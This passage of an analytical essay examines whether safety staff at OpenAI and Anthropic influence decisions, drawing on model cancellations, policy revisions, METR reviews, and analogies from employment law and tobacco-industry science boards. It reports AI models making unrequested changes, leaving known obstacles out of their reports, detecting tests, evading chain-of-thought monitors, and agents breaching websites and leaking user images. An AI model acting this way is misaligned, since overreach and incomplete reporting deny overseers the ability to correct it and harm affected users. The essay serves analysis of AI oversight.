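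These two failings are worse together. Suppose a programmer asks the model to fix one file, and it also changes a database to make the fix work. The programmer can undo the database change if the model reports it, but won't know there is anything to undo if the model reports only the change to the file.

In a statement quoted in Kobie (2026), *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it hits an obstacle. A model that stops to ask at every difficulty is safe but not very useful. The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was therefore partly a judgement about how much overreach to accept in return for persistence. That bar also doesn't correspond to any of the capability thresholds in the 2025 framework, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.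 OpenAI seems to have done more than the framework clearly required.

OpenAI decided to scrap Astra 6.1 a day before its annual developer event, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. It had originally planned to launch in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the safety report, OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But the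 comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much more honest than the cancelled model.

In other respects the new model was harder to oversee than GPT-6 Astra. It showed more signs of detecting tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI strengthened its internal security and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting the problems plainly but doubts that its measures would be enough when the stakes were highest.

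OpenAI also went ahead with another model in the 6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Terra. In late October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for Terra, with tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The safety finding stopped one model for some weeks and probably improved its successor, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than the word "cancelled" suggests.

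### Pauses in training and limited releases

Seven weeks before that cancellation, OpenAI had slowed work on GPT-6 Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI announced further changes on August 18, after it had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and another unreleased model had breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company tightened the isolation of its test environments and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also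 began rewriting its safety framework.

The August slowdown is arguably better evidence for the influence of safety staff than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had published a threshold long before, its testing indicated that a model might reach it, and the company then did roughly what its framework called for. It took three steps that few customers would have asked for. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorized, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions.

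But OpenAI released Astra only 24 days after news of the slowdown, with some known problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that models of this class could evade chain-of-thought monitors when testers told them to. It also found Astra less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. In later simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson reports. Different tests can produce different results without anyone being dishonest, but OpenAI's own tests could not settle whether Astra was safer than earlier models.

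In late September, just before it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI halted training of its latest models. According to Kobie, the company had by then admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Safety staff may well have argued for the pause, but the company had strong reasons to stop even if they had said nothing.

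The evidence that Anthropic delayed training is weaker. Nolan reports that the company took steps to pause training after its own models escaped, but does not confirm that it delayed a particular run.

Anthropic's better-documented cases concern safeguards and limited access. In May 2025, it put filters against biological weapons on Claude Opus 4 because its testers could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although the company had not established that it did. It later withheld Claude Mythos from the public and offered it only to approved organizations.

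In February 2026 Anthropic was similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its junior researchers. It decided that the model did not meet the threshold but admitted that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one. This was a smaller success, since a report burdens a company much less than a delay does, but Anthropic kept a promise that its framework did not require it to make.

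### Computing power and testing time

Most of the known defeats of safety staff were over resources. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to getting that share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left that month and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work more deeply across its research.

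The promise was vague from the start. According to Fortune, the team never got a clear account of how to calculate the 20 percent, or of whether it would arrive evenly over the four years. The pledge also covered only a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, so the team's share could shrink quickly even if OpenAI kept its word. If the company's computing power tripled in a year, the promised amount would be less than 7 percent of the new total.

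Safety staff are probably more likely to lose this kind of decision than a dispute over a launch. Companies allocate processors every week, product teams have customers waiting, and the press rarely reports a refused request. The effect may not appear until years later, when the company needs a method that doesn't exist.

Testing time has a similar problem. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, speech and images. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic dangers into one week and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal later put the time at nine days and reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference. It also reported that an analysis after the launch found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard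 for persuasion.

OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible told the Post that there had been enough time to finish the tests but that the company was rethinking its approach. Both could be true, because a team can finish every test on its list and still have no time to check a strange result. The later finding on persuasion suggests that the short testing time mattered, although no one has tied any serious harm to it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies.

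The pressure continued after GPT-4o. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to assess some new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is plausible for tests with a fixed list of questions, but less so for open-ended testing, where people look for dangers nobody has listed.

OpenAI has closed several other teams. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for much more capable AI. In early 2026 it disbanded a small team devoted to the company's mission and called the change a routine reorganization. In August 2026 it dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*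 (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents.

In the same month as that last closure, OpenAI slowed Astra and paused its largest planned run, so somebody was still doing safety work and executives were still acting on it. Closing a team therefore doesn't necessarily mean that safety staff have lost their influence. Spreading them across a company can even help them, just as reformers at one of the hospitals Kellogg studied gained from meeting people of other ranks. But it may also leave nobody responsible for the result, and research on diversity programmes found that such responsibility mattered a great deal.

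### Anthropic's revised promises

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. Some changes added detail or stricter requirements, but others removed constraints.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted several lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. A three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it, but doubling the interval mainly changed the rule to fit the company's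 practice.

In May 2025, Anthropic made a more important revision to the security standard for its most dangerous models. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats Anthropic had to guard against. The company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, so it no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights. It called this a minor revision and, eight days later, released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

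Then in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its general promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". But it promises to follow some of them if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

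The rewritten policy adopts Karnofsky's argument for staying in the race, and he publicly supported the change. Kaplan, the officer responsible for the policy, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training. Some of the people most responsible for safety wanted the change, so management did not simply defeat the safety staff. The change may have been an honest correction. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

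The rewrite gave safety staff some new tools. Anthropic must now publish risk reports explaining why it thinks a model's benefits justify its dangers, and outsiders review some of the reports. But staff can no longer oppose a launch by pointing out that the required safeguards aren't ready and that the company promised under the old policy not to go ahead without them. They can now argue that going ahead would be unwise and that the company will have to explain its decision.

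The new policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In November 2026, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. Its own plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. Protecting its model weights against the most capable states is among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic has not promised to follow alone.

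### METR's reviews

Safety staff are meant to make models less dangerous, which frameworks and cancelled releases don't directly measure. The best outside assessment of whether models have become less dangerous is METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

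The risk can be split into three chances: that a model is able to cause a catastrophe (C), that an able model would try (M), and that the safeguards would fail to stop it (F).

risk = C × M × F

With made-up values of C = 2 percent, M = 50 percent and F = 50 percent, the risk is 0.5 percent, and it is that low mainly because C is low. Alignment researchers try to reduce M and safeguards teams try to reduce F, but in this example both are still 50 percent. If the next models raise C to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 12.5 percent.

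If METR's conclusion is right, risk was low in 2026 mostly because Anthropic's other researchers had not yet raised it, which is uncomfortable for safety staff. Those researchers may be raising it quickly. In November METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

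METR's finding doesn't prove that alignment training has failed, since the training may have worked quite well without anyone yet being able to demonstrate it. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing material withheld from the public, it also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviews are partly an achievement of safety staff. Anthropic's policy calls for outside scrutiny of risk reports, and people inside the company had to write the reports and answer questions. METR published a harsh judgement. Most industries allow less scrutiny than this. The reviews help outsiders know how large the danger is, but they don't reduce it unless someone acts on them.

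### What caused a cancellation

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra until it saw the test results, and its head of safety systems gave safety as the reason for cancelling the model. This is good evidence that the results influenced the decision, but weaker evidence that the safety staff did, because OpenAI was under several other pressures to cancel.

One is product quality. A business that uses an agent to tidy its files doesn't want it to make other changes without reporting them, so an ordinary product manager might have rejected the model too. OpenAI has released models with failings that customers are less likely to notice. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could both evade monitoring in some tests, which worries safety researchers far more than it worries ordinary customers. The pattern has an exception, because customers would presumably also object to GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency not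 to mention obstacles.

OpenAI also had legal and reputational reasons to be cautious. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. By late September OpenAI was also answering for its agents' break-ins and preparing to sell shares to the public, so another rogue model would have been very expensive. OpenAI had little reason to invent a safety problem. Jackson mentions the suspicion that companies advertise danger to attract interest, but notes that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

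These explanations don't exclude each other, and the question is how likely OpenAI would have been to cancel without its safety staff. Let p be the chance of cancellation with them and q the chance if only product managers and lawyers had checked the model. Provided that safety staff never make a cancellation less likely, the chance that they were necessary to one that did occur is:

(p − q) / p

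If p is 90 percent and q is 40 percent, the answer is about 56 percent. If the model was such a poor product that q is 80 percent, the answer falls to about 11 percent. We can't determine q from the public evidence, so giving the staff full credit, or none, is mostly guesswork.

The most useful evidence that safety staff stopped a release would be a dated recommendation against it from the Safety Advisory Group, written while product executives still wanted to launch. A pass mark that the staff set before they saw the results would also help, because executives who had already decided to cancel could not have chosen it to justify their decision. Investigators could also look for a concern that only safety staff had raised, or for a model that customers had tried and liked but the company withheld. It would be just as informative to know how often the group recommended delay and the leadership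 overruled it, because outsiders can't estimate the group's influence if the company publishes only the cases in which it took the advice.

The August slowdown meets this standard fairly well, because OpenAI had set the threshold in advance and the danger was that the model was too good at something customers might pay for. But the Hugging Face breach had become public by the time OpenAI took its fullest measures, which helped the staff. Their findings may have the most influence when an incident has made executives willing to listen and tests have shown what to fix.

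### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. He points to the company's failures to contain its models and its delay in telling Australian officials about the breach there. His larger objection is that any developer, even a well-run one, gains from having the best model on the market, and if it holds back, its competitors can use the time to overtake it.

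Safety staff can't solve this problem from inside one company. Even if they persuade their leaders to cancel a model, they have no say over what Google, Meta or SpaceXAI releases the following week. Doing their job well may also put their employer further behind competitors with weaker safety staff.

Anthropic agrees with much of this. Its policy says it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. A company can hold this view sincerely and also find it convenient, since it lets the company put off the hardest obligations until somebody else imposes them on everyone.

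Outside organizations already do some of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But testing the model didn't give either organization a veto, and the institute published its finding about unsanctioned attacks 25 days after the model launched.

A regulator with the power to refuse a release would depend on the companies for access and much of its expertise, and it might be slow or give in to political pressure. It would also need people inside the companies who know where the problems are. But it would make safety staff's warnings harder to dismiss, because leadership can now reject a warning from the safety team but could not overrule a regulator who had read the same warning.

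## How insiders make a company look trustworthy

A regulator would probably give a safety team's warning more weight than a campaigner's, because the team has worked with the model. Critics worry that this credibility also helps the company. In their account, when a respected person joins a company or signs its plans, others trust the company more, and some check on it weakens. For example, a legislator might drop a bill, a journalist might not ask a question, or an independent critic might take a job at the company.

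For the criticism to hold, legislators must hear about a hire, trust the company more because of it, and then drop a demand they would have made. A legislator can think well of Anthropic and still vote to regulate it. Suppose 40 percent of a legislative committee hear that a well-known researcher has joined a company, 30 percent of those members trust the company more as a result, and 20 percent of those then drop a demand. The hire has then changed the position of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4 percent of the committee. With these made-up numbers, one hire has little effect, but companies make many hires, and changing one member's position matters a great deal if she chairs the committee.

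Remmelt Ellen's argument about legitimacy is mostly about trust, and he more or less assumes that trusting a company weakens the checks on it. The best measurements of that effect come from American employment law, where the people deciding whether to trust a company were federal judges.

### Judges and equal opportunity offices

Congress prohibited discrimination at work in 1964 but did not say what employers had to set up to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue that employers, and later courts, came to treat these structures as a sign of compliance. They call the process legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law is supposed to govern help decide what it means.

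They tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students read every opinion and recorded how the judge treated the employer's policies, offices and procedures. A judge "deferred" to one of these if he or she used it as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. A judge who examined a policy even briefly before approving it did not count as deferring.

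*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) shows that deference in the same opinions increased over the period. Trial judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. Appeal judges never deferred before 1980, but by the mid-1990s they did so in almost 30 percent of opinions.

In 1984 an appeal court held it against a dismissed worker that he had not used his employer's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also accepted that he had lost his job in a workforce reduction, although he was the only person the employer let go. In another case, a woman sued over harassment by her immediate supervisor, the person to whom company policy told her to report it. The policy also didn't promise to protect employees from retaliation. The judge acknowledged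 these flaws but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the company.

Employers won more often when judges deferred, that is, accepted a structure such as a grievance procedure without examining it. In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, each structure accepted this way was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43 percent, that means a chance of about 20 percent. Each structure that a judge had examined and found adequate was associated with a fall of about 70 percent in the odds. An unexamined grievance procedure therefore helped an employer nearly as much as one that had passed inspection, which gave employers little reason to make theirs work.

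Judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the grievance procedure afterwards, and Krieger and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out from written opinions. They have some evidence against it, because the pattern holds when they compare opinions by the same judge and is stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. The strength of each employee's evidence is harder to control for. A judge may not bother to investigate the grievance procedure when the employee's claim is weak.

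Deference was most common when the employee had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motive. Outsiders can't observe most of what matters about an AI company's safety either, so a regulator might defer too. But a specialist agency might do better than a judge with a crowded docket, because it can spend months on one company. The sample covers offices and procedures rather than famous individuals, so it bears on whether formal structures win trust and weaken outside oversight, but not on whether hiring a respected person has the same effect.

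The timing of the trend is odd if judges were treating these structures as information. A safety or equal opportunity office ought to reassure people less as it becomes more common. Suppose 30 percent of companies are careful and all of those have a safety team, as does a share r of the careless ones. The chance that a company with a team is careful is then:

P(careful | team) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7r)

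If only 20 percent of careless companies have a safety team, a company with a team has a 68 percent chance of being careful, so the team is good evidence. If 90 percent of them have one, the chance is 32 percent, barely above the 30 percent an observer would have guessed without knowing about the team. Judges became more trusting while the structures were becoming standard. All the frontier AI companies now employ safety staff, so learning that a particular one does shouldn't change anyone's opinion of it much, though the team's budget and record still might.

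### Experiments on perceived fairness

Experiments avoid some of the problems with the court data because the experimenter decides who sees a reassuring structure. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reported six such experiments. In one, 245 white Americans read about an invented investment company. Half saw its diversity statement, and the others saw a mission statement with almost the same wording but no mention of diversity. Some also saw figures showing that the company had promoted 28 percent of its white employees and only 10 percent of its minority employees, some saw equal rates, and the rest saw no figures.

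Participants who read the diversity statement rated the company's treatment of minorities slightly higher than those who read the mission statement, at 4.63 versus 4.33 on a seven-point scale. The promotion figures had a much larger effect, with average ratings of 5.25 when promotions were equal and 3.88 when they were unequal. The diversity statement made a clear difference only among participants who saw no promotion figures, but the experiment was too small to show that its effect differed between the groups.

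A second experiment tested the effect of a training course for managers, which is closer to a check. Sixty-six white men looked at 40 job applicants, half of them women, whose qualifications exactly matched the men's. The company then shortlisted seven men and three women. Some participants had read that its managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success", while the others had read about the same course with the name "Fostering Employee Success". The first group rated the company as fairer to women (5.65 against 5.05) and said they would be less likely to side with women who sued it (2.57 against 3.23). The difference in support for the lawsuit only just reached statistical significance, and saying in an online survey how you would judge a lawsuit is very different from sitting on a jury.

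Even people with a personal stake in a company's conduct can be reassured by appearances. In *It's fair for us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues found that women also rated a company as fairer to women, and supported a sexism lawsuit less, when it offered diversity training. In a related study, diversity awards generally had no effect on Latino participants who doubted that society was just, but did affect those with more faith in society, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination*. By analogy, a safety team would do little to reassure people who already distrust AI companies. It would mostly affect people inclined to trust them, who may well include the legislators whose votes decide a bill.

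### The tobacco industry's scientific advisers

Tobacco companies set out to use scientists' reputations to look trustworthy, and lawsuits later forced them to hand over documents that show this. Between 1950 and 1952, researchers published studies of smokers and experiments on animals that linked smoking to cancer. Newspapers and magazines reported the findings, and in December 1953 the heads of most of the large American tobacco companies met with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, at the Plaza Hotel in New York.

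The Justice Department (2003) reconstructed these meetings in the findings it asked a court to adopt in its racketeering case against the tobacco industry. This is one side's account, although the judge ruled largely for the government in 2006. In an early memo, Hill & Knowlton wrote that the companies had "only one problem -- confidence, and how to establish it". The firm recommended a joint committee to sponsor independent research on smoking and health, with announcements in the news and in advertisements.

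John Hill, who ran the PR firm, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. According to the historian Allan Brandt in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill thought advertising could not win the public's confidence because everyone knew it was self-interested. Science, however, had a reputation for being disinterested. His staff rejected personal attacks on the cancer researchers and blanket assurances of safety as shortsighted, and looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

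On January 4, 1954, the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people. They promised to support research into all phases of tobacco use and health, under a scientist of national standing and an advisory board with no interest in the cigarette business. When they announced this, they had not yet recruited the scientist or any of the board members. A week earlier, the executives had only agreed to start looking for a director, who would then help recommend the board.

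The committee's scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who believed that cancer was largely hereditary. He was highly respectable, having been president of the University of Michigan and led the country's main anti-cancer society. The other members of the Scientific Advisory Board included established medical researchers from Cornell, the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins. The tobacco companies selected the board, and the first one included nobody known to think that cigarettes caused disease. Robert Hockett, the associate scientific director, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

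The board gave grants to real scientists, but mostly for work only distantly related to whether smoking caused cancer. Little testified in a 1960 trial that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke. He thought they would be a waste of time because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He also dismissed animal experiments as relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology. These two kinds of research had started the scare about smoking. When researchers surveyed the committee's grant holders in 1989, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. In *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across the industry's publications. Papers that tobacco companies funded or took part in were mainly about chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology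 and agriculture, and much less often about health.

The companies used the research programme to present the harm of smoking as an open question. In 1957 Little wrote in a magazine that the industry would support research until direct experiments proved or disproved the charges against smoking. The following year the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, announced that the industry was spending millions on unbiased research to find the truth. The companies could keep making these claims for decades because the committee avoided the research most likely to settle the matter.

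People in and around the industry spoke differently in private. In 1958 scientists from British American Tobacco toured the United States and Canada, met leading researchers inside and outside the industry, and reported that all but one of them believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1970 the director of research at Philip Morris wrote of the research council, as the committee was by then called, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. In 1977 the president of American Tobacco complained that the council's scientific director was also something close to a grant recipient, an arrangement hardly compatible with an independent programme. Two advisory board members received grants from the programme in every year they served. Most of the grant holders who answered the 1989 survey thought smoking caused serious disease.

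So the scheme didn't require the scientists to lie, or even to agree with the companies. A cell biologist could take the money, do honest work on cells, believe that cigarettes killed people, and still add a respectable name to the companies' list. Industry money can also change what researchers find, but the companies would have gained something from the names even if the money had never changed a finding.

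It is less clear how much the cigarette companies gained from their advisory board. Cigarette sales per person in the United States fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose for most of the following decade, as one would expect if the board had reassured smokers. But the companies were heavily promoting filter cigarettes in the same years, and smokers who thought filters were safer could have been reassured without hearing about the board. Nicotine is also addictive, which makes the recovery in sales even harder to attribute to the board.

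Regulators' behaviour is slightly better evidence. When the National Cancer Institute set out to develop a less hazardous cigarette, it invited tobacco representatives onto the planning group because it assumed that manufacturers wanted safer cigarettes and would cooperate. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew their voluntary agreements were ineffective. The paper reports that they promoted the agreements to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. In both cases, governments treated the industry as a partner, but neither case can be traced to the advisory board in particular. There is excellent evidence of what the companies intended, but much weaker evidence of how far the scientists' names delayed regulation. The state governments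 that sued the companies evidently thought the research council mattered, because the 1998 settlement dissolved it. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that the 2006 verdict then barred the companies from rebuilding it in another form.

AI safety staff test directly for the dangers that worry people and publish some of the bad results, whereas Little's board kept away from the question of whether smoking was harmful. AI companies mostly admit the danger and ask for trust in how they handle it, while the tobacco companies denied the harm. Respected safety staff may therefore be even more useful to AI companies than scientists were to the cigarette makers.

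### AI companies and their audiences

AI companies tell outsiders about their safety work, including potential recruits and legislators. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it also invited researchers to apply. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that OpenAI tested its models extensively and consulted outside experts before releasing them.

The effect on recruits is the easiest to believe because Ellen and Holden Karnofsky both accept it, although Karnofsky counts it as a benefit. If those recruits would otherwise have worked for an outside evaluator or a government institute, outside checks are weaker because fewer people are available to do them. Neither Ellen nor Karnofsky measures how many recruits joined because the company looked trustworthy, and high pay and access to the best models must explain much of the recruitment.

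The evidence is mixed on whether a safety team makes legislators more lenient towards a company. In July 2024, after the Superalignment team had broken up, five senators wrote to OpenAI and asked whether it would honour its promise of computing power for that work. The team had given them something specific to ask about, and they pressed the company harder as a result. They may still have been more lenient in 2023, when the team was new and its leaders were still there, but we can't tell from one letter.

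Public opinion offers some evidence against the critics, because it shows little sign that safety teams reassure the public on a large scale. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 82 percent of American voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. The companies already employed well-known safety researchers by then. The poll didn't ask whether voters knew about those researchers, so trust might have been even lower without them.

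Nolan observes that before September 2026, former employees had mostly aimed their public criticism at OpenAI, and that Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, had largely avoided it. We would expect this if Anthropic's safety staff were protecting its reputation among AI researchers and the people who follow them, but also if Anthropic had behaved better or its employees were more loyal.

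Of the audiences for a company's safety work, investors are the one critics have the least evidence about. Both companies were preparing to sell shares in autumn 2026, and Nolan describes them as struggling to balance safety research and safety messaging against winning over software developers. An investor might like a strong safety team because it makes an expensive accident less likely, but also dislike it because it could hold back a product. Investors reacted nervously to talk of safety problems around the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that they do worry about products being held back.

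The claim that safety staff raise trust in AI companies, and that this trust weakens regulation, remains largely an assertion. Ellen argues for it but doesn't measure it, and the evidence from judges and cigarettes makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. Someone could test much of it cheaply by copying the experiments on diversity statements. All participants would read about an AI company with the same record of incidents, and some would also read that it had a safety team led by a famous researcher. All of them would then say whether they supported a licensing law. The experiment would be especially useful with legislative staff, who have more influence over such laws than the average online participant.

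AI law has already started to resemble employment law in one respect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first safety frameworks themselves, and California later built its requirements around frameworks of this kind. As with equal opportunity offices, the companies had a large part in deciding what compliance looks like. California can fine a large developer for not following its framework, which goes further than many of the judges in employment cases did. But an official who checks whether a company followed its framework may never ask whether the framework was any good. In employment law, the Supreme Court eventually moved in employers' favour, ruling in 1998 that an employer could escape liability for some harassment if the victim knew about its complaint procedure and hadn't used it.

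### When appearances become binding

Structures that a company adopts for show can later constrain it. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (Mary-Hunter McDonnell, Brayden King and Sarah Soule, 2015) followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists repeatedly attacked defended themselves with measures such as creating board committees on social responsibility and publishing reports. These measures were partly meant to improve appearances, but they also helped independent monitors and made the companies more accountable, and the companies became more receptive to later challenges.

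The five senators did something similar when they quoted OpenAI's promise back to it. A company that has never promised anything about computing power doesn't have to explain why it fell short. But McDonnell and her co-authors measured how companies responded to activists, and a company can become more receptive to activists, and grant many of their requests, without doing much less harm.

*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting system. The system was supposed to allocate money by calculation, but officials kept allocating it at their own discretion. To keep up the appearance, the agency had to hire people who could operate the system. These new employees believed in it, and as they grew in number and influence, its calculations gradually began to replace the officials' discretion in determining where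 the money went.

Many safety staff hope to gain power from inside the company. It may hire them for its reputation and give them little power at first, but they know how the tests work, and some of them will be promoted. Formal co-optation would then lead to what Selznick called informal co-optation, in which the people an organization absorbs come to share actual power.

The tobacco advisers brought about no similar change in more than forty years. They kept their university posts and came in to judge grant proposals, so they had no part in running a tobacco company and could not gradually take one over. The industry's lawyers also arranged their own research projects without needing the board's approval. Safety staff are in a much better position because they work inside the company every day and nobody can release a model under its framework without their tests. But they are in a weaker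 position than Tilcsik's budget staff, because the agency's old guard was shrinking, whereas the product side of an AI company grows with every successful model and executives can rewrite a framework when it gets in the way. One agency is also weak grounds for optimism, since Tilcsik chose to write about it because something unusual had happened there.

Much would depend on which employees the company can't do without. The officials Tilcsik studied needed people who understood the new system because they couldn't operate it themselves. If safety tests become so technical that executives can't tell whether a model has passed without asking the safety staff, those staff will have some power, even if no one intended it. They may lose that power if the tests become routine enough for a product team to run.

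### Warnings from inside

A safety researcher's reputation helps a company look trustworthy, but it also makes people listen when the researcher criticizes the company. When Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks added, in a personal capacity, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Several researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings over the previous few years. Nolan treats the support from people who still worked at the company as what was new.

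There is good reason to find such statements persuasive. Hubinger's employer, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and he had nothing obvious to gain by saying publicly that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. People would expect a campaigner to say the same thing. Hubinger's job also gives him direct knowledge of Anthropic's alignment work, and he would have neither that knowledge nor the job title if he had taken the critics' advice and stayed away. His warning is a benefit of having worried people inside the company, and Ellen's argument about legitimacy leaves it out.

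A company can still gain from some kinds of warning. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff justify the race with the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Anyone who accepts that theory can hear that AI is terrifying and conclude that Anthropic should be the one to build it. Marks's remark about less responsible competitors fits this reading well, even if he meant it as a criticism. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan fits less well, because it concerns Anthropic's own shortcomings and gives the listener no reason to prefer the company to its rivals.

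Little never did anything comparable. He spent those years telling smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes were killing them, although he had the standing to say that they probably were, and newspapers would certainly have printed it.

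## How hiring and pay shift expert judgement

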